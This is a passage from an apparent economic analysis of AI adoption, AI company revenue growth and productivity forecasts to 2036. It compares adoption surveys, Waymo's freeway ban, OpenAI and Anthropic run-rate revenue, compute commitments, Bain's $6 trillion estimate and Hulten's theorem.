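### What the surveys find, and why they disagree

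Estimates of the share of firms or workers using AI range from about a quarter to more than three quarters, depending on the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of these surveys for the Federal Reserve. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports Gallup's poll of employees, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

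| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6%, October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45%, May 2026 |
| Gallup | Workers who use AI in their role | 52%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms that actively use AI | 69%, early 2026 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78%, November 2025 |

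Much of the gap comes from counting firms in some surveys and workers in others. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of the workforce, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent and employ 56 percent. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts Census results showing that 40.7 percent of firms in the largest size group used AI by October, against 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees. Those results average about 23 percent if every firm counts equally and about 34 percent if every job does.

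Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18 percent, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Manufacturers' reported use more than doubled when the wording changed. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison wonders whether this will affect the answers. If it does, the trend in the first table will be hard to continue.

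One in five employees told Gallup they were unsure whether their organization had adopted AI, and around a tenth of firms gave the Census Bureau a similar reply. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel pressure to report that they use AI.

AI use differs widely by sector. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail and 19.8 percent nationally, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

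In all of these surveys, most use is light. Only 15 percent of workers told Gallup they used AI daily. Executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The St. Louis Fed asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they did with AI. The researchers found that fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the people who do them, and no task exceeded 70 percent. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

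### What slows adoption down

An employer who buys an AI product gains little until the work around it changes. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, including one hour to write the decision letter, and most of the remaining time is spent waiting for documents and signatures. An assistant that writes the letter instantly saves an hour of labor, but the customer still waits about ten days. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to change who approves what and let software request the missing documents. These changes are slow, and someone usually objects to them.

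AI also needs access to records that employers have good reasons to protect. Measures of how exposed tasks are to AI predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but the St. Louis Fed finds that only 16.8 percent do. Much of their work involves patient files. AI use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for compliance, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

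In some professions, employers face legal obstacles to using AI even when it works. According to AI Frontiers, AI reads some medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with medical device rules, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. Nobody has settled who pays when the software misses a tumor. The European Union's AI Act adds requirements by classing medical AI as high-risk. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, give such obstacles a large role, which is one reason their growth forecasts are low.

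Trust seems to depend heavily on experience. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed found that some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and that age, education and sex explain little of the difference. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This could mean that people learn what AI is good for by trying it, although those who benefit most are also the most likely to keep using it.

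Computing capacity limits the heaviest use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If everyone in the 37 percent of American jobs that can be done from home used as much, the bill would be about $35 trillion a year, more than the country's GDP. No supplier has nearly enough chips for that. For any given level of quality, the limit is temporary. At the rate of price decline that Korinek and McKelvey estimate, one year later the same year's use would cost about $36,000 per person. But each new frontier model starts out expensive, so the best agents may stay scarce even as the previous year's become cheap.

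### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis show that a product can work well for years and still be rare. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet Americans make billions of car trips a week, and Waymo accounts for only about one in ten thousand of them.

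A California regulator then restricted Waymo's expansion. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones and nothing collided, but it stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway service had covered five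 of the company's 13 operating areas.

Waymo's good average record did not protect it, because the department was concerned about one recurring kind of mistake. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Unlike a single human driver's error, a fault in Waymo's software can put the whole fleet at risk of mistakenly driving into roadworks. Regulators of AI doctors or AI accountants could reason in the same way.

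Institutions caused only part of the delay in adopting driverless cars. The cars also lack the last few percent of reliability, since those that repeatedly enter construction zones are missing an ability that human drivers have. Waymo also has to buy vehicles and build depots, while a company selling a chat assistant does not. Driverless cars are therefore a good guide to how fast AI will be adopted in physical or dangerous work, but probably too pessimistic a guide to its adoption in offices.

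### The case for faster adoption

General AI products run on phones and computers people already own, so a firm can give its whole staff a chat assistant in an afternoon. By contrast, electrifying a factory meant wiring the building, and computerizing an office meant buying computers. When a better model comes out, the provider replaces the old one remotely.

AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. AI Frontiers mentions compliance and regulatory approvals, which AI could partly automate and electricity could not. Coding agents can connect a company's old databases to new software, a job that has delayed many computer projects. AI Frontiers associates Goldman Sachs with the view that investors will pay to remove obstacles wherever doing so is profitable enough. That seems right for missing software but much less so for a licensing board, whose members gain nothing from the profit.

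The most important point for 2036 is that each new ability can start another S-curve. Suppose chat assistants level off at 10 percent of working hours, and agents that finish whole jobs then spread with a ceiling of 30 percent, a midpoint in 2032 and a speed of 0.7. By 2036 agents would account for 28 percent of hours, bringing the total to 38 percent. A forecaster who fitted one curve to chat assistants would have expected 10 percent. The St. Louis Fed found that people who have learned to use AI in one part of their lives are more likely to use it elsewhere, so later waves may also spread faster.

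Recent Census figures give this case some support. The share of firms using AI rose by about half a percentage point a month between November 2025 and early May 2026, and by nearly one point a month between May and October. Single survey rounds are noisy, but AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly over the same period.

AI Frontiers proposes watching whether adoption accelerates in regulated, labor-intensive sectors like health care, which would suggest that institutional barriers are weakening. Kent Applied's figures show AI use among health care and social assistance firms rising from 18.1 percent to 27.6 percent in eleven months, which widened the sector's lead over the national average from about 1 percentage point to 3. However, the barriers have so far weakened mainly for shallow use, since a clinic counts as a user if a single employee drafts letters with AI, and only about a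 tenth of licensed practical nurses use it.

### Productivity and jobs so far

Workers report that AI saves them time, but most executives report no effect on productivity. The share of American working hours that workers say they save with AI rose from 1.6 percent to 2.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Researchers on the Real-Time Population Survey calculated that the earlier figure implied 1.3 percent higher labor productivity, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. At the same ratio, 2.2 percent of hours would imply about 1.8 percent. Yet nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

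These results conflict less than they appear to. A gain of 1 or 2 percent spread over three years is hard for an executive to notice. Workers also spend some of the time they save on longer breaks or on polishing work that was already good enough, which doesn't add to output. And people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them without AI. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

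The most discussed employment figure is an estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report projects the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual number of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report finds that employers are cutting back on hiring rather than laying people off.

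The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between white-collar employment and its trend to AI. The decline began in April 2023, and that September only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. The best models of the time could do only a few minutes' worth of programming. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, both of which the researchers mention as possible causes. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. Lowering the assumed growth in white-collar employment after 2019 by 0.3 percentage points a year removes nearly half of the missing jobs.

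Evidence about young workers is more directly tied to AI. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the wider economy. However, that average includes the hiring boom. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Comparing majors rules out causes that affect all graduates alike, but not any slump that hit software companies hardest, since computing majors are among the most exposed.

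Tabarrok cites a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3 percent said it had raised it and 2.0 percent said it had lowered it. He takes this as good news, but it doesn't quite rule out jobs lost through reduced hiring, because a manager who never advertises a post may not think of that as a change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more functions, or investing more in it, were more likely to report cuts. If that pattern holds as firms use AI more, the small effects of 2026 will be a poor guide to employment in the 2030s.

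### How Oxford Economics reaches 3.5 percent

Oxford Economics bases its forecast in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) almost entirely on exposure and adoption. For each sector, it estimates how much of the work generative AI could do or help with, then combines the sectors into a figure for each country. It then multiplies that figure by the share of those tasks for which firms actually use AI. In the forecast, this adoption share follows an S-curve that steepens towards 2030 and reaches 80 percent in most advanced economies by 2040. The main forecast also assumes that AI mainly helps workers rather than replacing them.

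The economists estimate that generative AI will make the US economy about 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade and 4.5 percent in the long run, so nearly four fifths of the eventual gain arrives within ten years. The ten-year gain averages about 0.34 percentage points a year. It is more than twice the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 1.5 percent by 2035, but the economists still place their forecast towards the cautious end of those published, whose long-run gains range from about 1 percent to more than 12 percent.

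Hypothetically, if AI could help with 30 percent of work, firms used it for 80 percent of that work, and each use cut costs by 19 percent, the gain would be 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.19, or about 4.6 percent. Faster adoption would bring that gain sooner, but raising it much further would require AI that can do more tasks or save more on each.

The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI is adopted and how adoption affects workers. World growth in the 2030s averages 2.4 percent a year in the main forecast, close to 3 percent if adoption is fast, and 2.2 percent if adoption is slow and the benefits are smaller than expected. If adoption is fast but many displaced workers can't find new jobs, growth is lower, at 2.8 percent, because their households spend less.

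Oxford Economics expects AI to raise productivity by at most 4.5 percent in the long run, which looks low beside the survey data. If the time that American workers report saving had raised productivity by 1.8 percent by mid-2026, the United States would already have had two fifths of that gain, with AI assisting only 6.3 percent of working hours. Either much of the saved time never becomes output, or Oxford Economics allows too little for deeper use and for agents that can take on whole jobs.

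## Extending AI revenue directly

Surveys don't establish how much the time saved by AI is worth, but AI companies' sales show what customers are willing to pay for AI. The most direct way to make a forecast is to extend those sales to 2036, and the result depends almost entirely on when sales growth slows.

### The record since 2024

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye 2026, Epoch AI) tracks the run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds their revenue together because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The table shows the paper's figures, plus a last row that combines the newest figure for each company.

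| Date | Combined run-rate revenue | Annual growth implied since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |
| October–November 2026 | About $131 billion | About 2.4 times |

The last row includes $81 billion for Anthropic, which was its revenue run rate on October 31 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to company announcements that Willison (2026) collected.

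Anthropic's growth has slowed but remains fast. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, to $17 billion. Revenue would multiply by 35 in a year if it grew 144 percent every quarter, and by 4.6 if it grew 47 percent. Even the slower rate is faster than the two companies together grew in 2024.

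OpenAI has slowed much more. It told investors that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for.

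A few months of data can't establish a new trend. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. If press reports of $65 billion at the end of July were right, the run rate grew 9 percent over August and September, then 14 percent in October. Over a year, the August and September pace would multiply the run rate by 1.7, and the October pace would multiply it by nearly 5.

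Extrapolation has so far predicted the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic better than the revenue of either company. Before Anthropic took the lead, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to both companies' revenue and found that it was growing 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and 10-fold at Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI's revenue would have grown from its level at the end of 2025 to about $58 billion by the end of October 2026, and Anthropic's to about $61 billion. OpenAI fell short of its projection and Anthropic far exceeded its own, but the projected total was within 10 percent of the actual total.

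### What a run rate counts

Anthropic calculates its run rate as

run rate = 13 × usage fees from the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

If a customer spends $100 million on a one-off project in October, this adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even though Anthropic will receive only $100 million. Anthropic cautions that holidays can distort the run rate and that it may include sales to customers who later turn out to have broken the rules. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, only slightly below the September run rate, which is about what one would expect from a company that grew throughout the quarter.

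The two companies also record some sales differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 worth of AI use through a cloud provider, which passes $60 on to the developer. Anthropic would record the full $100 as revenue, according to You and Bye, while OpenAI would record only the $60. Adding the two companies' figures therefore mixes two definitions of revenue.

In *Scoop* (Axios, September 29), Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but the later report implies about $50 billion at the same date. The higher figure probably includes the cloud providers' share. Using it would raise the combined total from $131 billion to about $151 billion and shrink Anthropic's lead from $31 billion to $11 billion.

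The larger risk for the whole market is counting the same spending twice. A software firm might buy $60 of model use from Anthropic, build it into a legal research tool, and charge a law firm $100. Adding both companies' sales gives $160, but the law firm spent only $100. Exponential View, a technology research newsletter that You and Bye cite, tries to remove this double counting. It put the whole generative AI market at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and You and Bye describe the total as approaching $200 billion in August.

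Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue, and Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of that cloud demand would exist without the investment. Anyone who adds cloud providers' AI sales to Anthropic's sales also counts the same dollar twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays for computing power.

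### Three paths to 2036

The paths below all start from $200 billion in revenue for the whole generative AI market in late 2026. They use today's prices and assume that world output grows 3 percent a year, from about $110 trillion now to $148 trillion in 2036.

On the first path, revenue triples every year. On the second, it triples in the first year, doubles in the second, grows 50 percent in the third and 30 percent in the fourth, and then grows 25 percent a year for the remaining six. You and Bye describe a similar slowdown, towards the 20 to 30 percent a year typical of mature technology giants. On the third path, revenue doubles in the first year, grows 50 percent in the second, and then grows only as fast as the world economy.

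| Years after late 2026 | Constant tripling | Gradual slowdown | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 billion | $600 billion | $400 billion |
| 2 | $1.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $600 billion |
| 3 | $5.4 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $620 billion |
| 5 | $49 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $660 billion |
| 6 | $146 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $680 billion |
| 10 | $11,800 trillion | $8.9 trillion | $760 billion |
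| Year 10 as a share of world output | 80 times | 6% | 0.5% |

If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will overtake world output shortly before the end of the sixth year. In a calculation they call very naive, You and Bye triple the revenue of the leading AI companies each year and get about the same date. These calculations imply that within about six years, either growth will slow or AI will transform the economy so much that today's output is no longer a sensible basis for comparison.

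The other two paths are both believable, and they differ by a factor of twelve. Next year's revenue won't show which path the market is on, because a market that triples in 2027 could be on either of the first two. Even a forecaster who is sure growth will slow gradually has to guess the growth rate of the 2030s. Lowering that rate from 25 to 15 percent a year cuts the 2036 forecast from $8.9 trillion to $5.4 trillion.

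The last row compares revenue with world output, which is a sum of value added. If AI companies paid 60 percent of their revenue to outside suppliers, their own value added in 2036 would be about $3.6 trillion on the middle path, or 2.4 percent of world output. Most of the rest would be value added by chip makers, cloud providers and power companies. The 6 percent share is therefore a fair estimate for the whole supply chain behind AI products, but far too high for the AI companies alone.

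AI revenue is also a poor guide to how much AI raises GDP. Headlines often present revenue and GDP as the same kind of quantity. *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026) compares the revenue that AI companies may need by 2031 with the GDP of individual countries, and finds that only the United States and China have a larger GDP. A fair comparison would use the combined sales of every firm in each country, which are much larger than its GDP.

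### The extrapolation to $100 trillion

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made the boldest forecast of this kind. It started with frontier AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion and extrapolated a trend in which revenue multiplies by 4.1 each year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031 ($20 billion × 4.1⁶ ≈ $95 trillion).

The group gives the result some weight, but not much. It admits there is "something silly" about the method, because every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually leveled off. It thinks AI could be an exception because, in principle, AI can do everything. It adds that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI. For these reasons, it prefers to extrapolate capabilities.

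One year later, revenue is ahead of the forecast. Growth of 4.1 times a year would have raised it from $20 billion to $82 billion by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone are already at about $131 billion. Part of the difference is that the forecast started too low, since You and Bye's later figures put the two companies at $30 billion at the start of 2026. From $131 billion, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031 at the same growth rate, or in 2034 at the slower rate since August.

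Neither date accounts for how much buyers could pay. AI companies can't collect $100 trillion from a world that produces $110 trillion unless they do nearly all of its work or the economy grows several times larger. The calculation therefore depends on separate evidence that one of these will happen. The revenue trend will reassure someone who already expects AI to do almost any job within six years, but it can't show that AI will be able to do those jobs.

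### New abilities or wider use

The outlook, according to You and Bye, depends on whether revenue grows because AI gains new abilities or because existing abilities reach more customers. Growth from reaching more customers slows after a few years, as the S-curves of adoption imply, but new abilities can add revenue for as long as AI keeps gaining them.

AI revenue so far looks like one S-curve stacked on another. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its revenue to an annual rate of over $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. The second surge came from coding agents, which You and Bye think crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

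Suppose annual revenue levels off at $100 billion for chat assistants, $500 billion for coding agents, and $2.5 trillion for agents that do other office work. If each product takes off as the previous one matures, total revenue will look like one long exponential. But if office agents never become reliable enough, the total will level off at $600 billion, about the same as in the early-stop path. Revenue data from the middle of the coding surge would look the same in both cases.

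Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of where its growth came from. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they had then. If that ratio held for the whole quarter, those customers brought in about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion, and new customers brought in about 27 percent of the total.

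Existing customers probably spend more mainly because Claude can do more, since they had already adopted the product and agents use far more computing than chat does. But some of the increase must come from diffusion inside large companies, where a successful trial in one department spreads to others.

OpenAI's stall also seems to support this view. Company insiders blame customers who have not increased their spending, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to the newest model. If diffusion were the main source of growth, one disappointing release would hardly matter within two months. However, GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-5.4 at Harvey's legal tasks, so progress on a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee more sales. Customers may also have moved to Anthropic, in which case OpenAI's figures are weak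 evidence about the market as a whole.

### Growth at this size has no precedent

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100 percent a year, as You and Bye acknowledge. Software companies' growth usually levels off a year or two after they find a product that sells. A forecaster relying on these patterns in early 2025 should have expected a slowdown, but the combined growth rate rose two years in a row.

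OpenAI's revenue growth looks more conventional on its own, because it has slowed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that the company's revenue grew 13.8 times a year for most of 2023 and 3.2 times a year from then until August 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026 it grew about 2.4 times, close to the 2.2 times that OpenAI had budgeted for the year. The combined trend stayed steep because Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly as OpenAI's growth slowed. If Anthropic's growth now slows too, the industry will need another company, or another kind of product, to keep tripling its revenue.

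Earlier signs of a slowdown have proved wrong, though. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had dropped to about 7 times a year after July 2025. Anthropic then grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. In its prospectus, the company now warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Companies that are about to sell shares have legal reasons to include such warnings, but arithmetic also supports this one, since another ninefold rise would take Anthropic's run-rate revenue to $729 billion, about the annual sales of the world's largest companies.

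### Price cuts

Competition has had a small effect on revenue so far. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52 percent instead of 47.

Prices for a fixed level of quality are falling much faster than this suggests. Korinek and McKelvey estimate a decline of 94 percent a year. At that rate, revenue can triple in a year only if customers buy about 50 times as much AI output, adjusted for quality (3 ÷ 0.06). AI companies have managed to increase revenue this much by replacing their models every few months. Customers keep paying frontier prices because they want the new model, and prices fall mostly for the older ones.

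That strategy works only while the best models keep improving. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) lists open-source models, OpenAI and Google among Anthropic's competitors, and notes that Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. If progress stopped, the makers of open models would soon catch up. Anyone with suitable computers could then run an equally good model, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

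This weakens one of You and Bye's more cautious predictions. They argue that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion within a year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities freeze in August 2027, because adoption will continue. Adoption probably would continue, but if prices fell by 80 percent, use would have to grow fivefold just to keep revenue at $300 billion. After a freeze, nearly everyone could therefore end up using AI while few companies earn much from it.

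### Gains that customers keep

Even with little competition, sellers may collect only a small part of what AI is worth. If they collected a tenth, the middle path's $8.9 trillion in sales would imply benefits of $89 trillion a year, or 60 percent of world output in 2036. If AI raised output by 15 percent, it would create about $22 trillion, and sellers would have to collect 40 percent of that to reach $8.9 trillion.

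The share could be that high. Nordhaus's 3 percent estimate is for innovators' profits, whereas AI revenue also has to cover chips, electricity and staff. An agent that does a $100 job might need $30 of computing, and no competitor could sell the job for less than that for long. These running costs keep AI revenue from falling as low as revenue from a drug or ordinary software could. As computing gets cheaper, that limit falls, and revenue could fall with it unless customers buy enough extra AI to make up the difference.

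The early-stop path is much easier to reconcile with AI companies capturing a modest share of the gain from AI. If their revenue is a tenth of the gain, $760 billion in revenue implies $7.6 trillion in benefits, about 5 percent of world output. So a forecaster could expect AI to raise living standards considerably and still expect AI companies to have disappointing sales.

Revenue can also grow faster than the gains. Many firms are paying for agents before they know whether the agents help. Usage fees involve no long commitment, and Ehsan points out that revenue from them can drop as fast as it rose.

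### What the compute contracts require

AI companies have signed contracts that only make sense if their revenue keeps growing. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

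After the first twelve months, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. The revenue needed to support them is

required revenue = compute spending ÷ share of revenue spent on compute

If Anthropic spends half of its revenue on compute, it needs about $234 billion in revenue a year, nearly three times its October run rate. If it can afford to spend only 30 percent, it needs $390 billion. Anthropic could reach the first figure even on the early-stop path with somewhat under 40 percent of the market, roughly its current share. The contracts are therefore a weaker sign of extreme expectations than their total suggests, although Anthropic will presumably sign more.

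The payments are hardest to cover in the first year, when $70.7 billion would take up 87 percent of the October run rate. Anthropic therefore needs to grow quickly to keep compute at even half of revenue. But buying too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter the company ran short of capacity and spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute at much higher prices. Rijo reports that this was a main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter.

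OpenAI's commitments require faster growth from a lower base. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, bristled when the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The venture investor Tunguz counts $1.15 trillion in commitments between 2025 and 2035. Using essentially the same formula, spending divided by one minus the gross margin, he concludes that OpenAI would need $577 billion in revenue by 2029. Its revenue, now $50 billion, would have to more than double every year for three years.

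That estimate is much less certain than Anthropic's schedule. The largest item, $350 billion for chips from Broadcom, is a guess based on planned electrical capacity, since the companies did not disclose a price. Tunguz also had to estimate how long some contracts last, and moving a large payment by two years changes the revenue OpenAI needs in 2029.

### Where the $6 trillion comes from

*AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 to pay for the data centers that companies are building today. This figure, which is much larger than the contracts above and often appears alongside them, comes from the consultancy Bain, in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026).

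Bain based its revenue estimate on forecast spending rather than signed contracts. It forecast that annual spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumed that capital spending should equal about 25 percent of revenue, as it tends to among cloud providers. At that ratio, the industry would need $6 trillion in annual revenue. If it could sustain capital spending at 40 percent of revenue, which is not unusual for a fast-growing business, it would need $3.75 trillion.

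The estimate also covers much more than general AI products. Dina gives Bain's breakdown:

| Source of revenue in 2031 | Bain's estimate |
|---|---|
| Consumer AI, from subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
| AI for businesses | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots with advertising that replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion |
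| Robots, simulations and other "physical AI" | $900 billion |

The $6 trillion is the revenue that would justify a certain level of spending. The five rows add up to at most $3.3 trillion, of which the first two, both existing products, make up $1.2–1.8 trillion. The remaining $2.7 trillion or so would have to come from things like AI-designed drugs and materials, for which Bain gives no amounts.

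On the gradual-slowdown path, generative AI revenue reaches $2.9 trillion in late 2031, well above Bain's range for existing products but less than half of $6 trillion. It passes $6 trillion about three years later. To reach $6 trillion by 2031, the market would have to double every year for five years.

Bain says funding the buildout would require adding about 1 percentage point to annual world growth. An extra point for five years would raise annual output by about $6 trillion, so Bain seems to count every dollar of AI revenue as a dollar of new GDP. But customers could pay for AI by spending less on other things, which would require less growth. If customers kept most of the gains from AI, the same revenue would accompany much more growth.

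The estimate changes quickly with companies' plans. A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. The estimate of required revenue has since tripled, for a target date only one year later. It would shrink just as fast if investors lost confidence, because companies that doubted they could earn $6 trillion would not spend $1.5 trillion a year on data centers.

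Such a cut would affect capability as well as sales. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Weak sales can likewise lead to smaller training runs and fewer new abilities to sell. The revenue and capability trends therefore aren't independent evidence about 2036, so a forecaster should gain only a little confidence from finding that they agree.

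## From cheaper tasks to national output

AI companies' sales measure what customers pay for AI, which may be only a small part of what AI adds to output. To estimate that contribution, economists start from the tasks that AI makes cheaper and calculate how much more a country can produce when those tasks need fewer people. Many use the same short formula, but their inputs differ so much that their ten-year estimates range from under 1 percent to about 20 percent.

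### Hulten's theorem

If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of a country's output and AI cuts its cost by 10 percent, the country can keep its books as before and still have 0.2 percent of its workers and machines left over to produce something else, so output rises by about 0.2 percent. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that this multiplication of share by cost saving works for a whole economy, however complicated the links between its industries.

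Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives a version for tasks. GDP is the value of all tasks, price times quantity, added together:

Y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + pₙyₙ

If AI lets the same labor and capital produce a little more of each task, GDP at current prices rises by the sum of pᵢ × dyᵢ, where dyᵢ is the extra quantity of task i. Dividing by Y gives the proportional rise:

dY/Y = sum over all tasks of (pᵢyᵢ/Y) × (dyᵢ/yᵢ)

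The first bracket is the task's share of GDP. The second is its productivity gain, which for a small change equals the cost saving. Labor and capital have stayed the same, so the whole rise counts as a gain in total factor productivity (TFP):

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

The formula can leave out where the spare bookkeepers go, because moving a few people between tasks hardly changes total output. In a competitive economy, the last hour of work is worth about the same in every task, since otherwise employers would pay people to move.

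This reasoning works only for small changes. A cost saving of 1 percent is practically the same as a 1 percent speed-up, but a saving of 75 percent is a fourfold speed-up, or 300 percent. For tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy, the formula gives 7.5 percent with one number and 30 percent with the other. The right answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the economy uses more of a task when it gets cheaper. If the tasks have a share s and their cost falls to a fraction c of what it was, a standard model gives

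new output ÷ old output = [1 − s + s × c^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output when 10% of tasks become 75% cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 8% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 15% |
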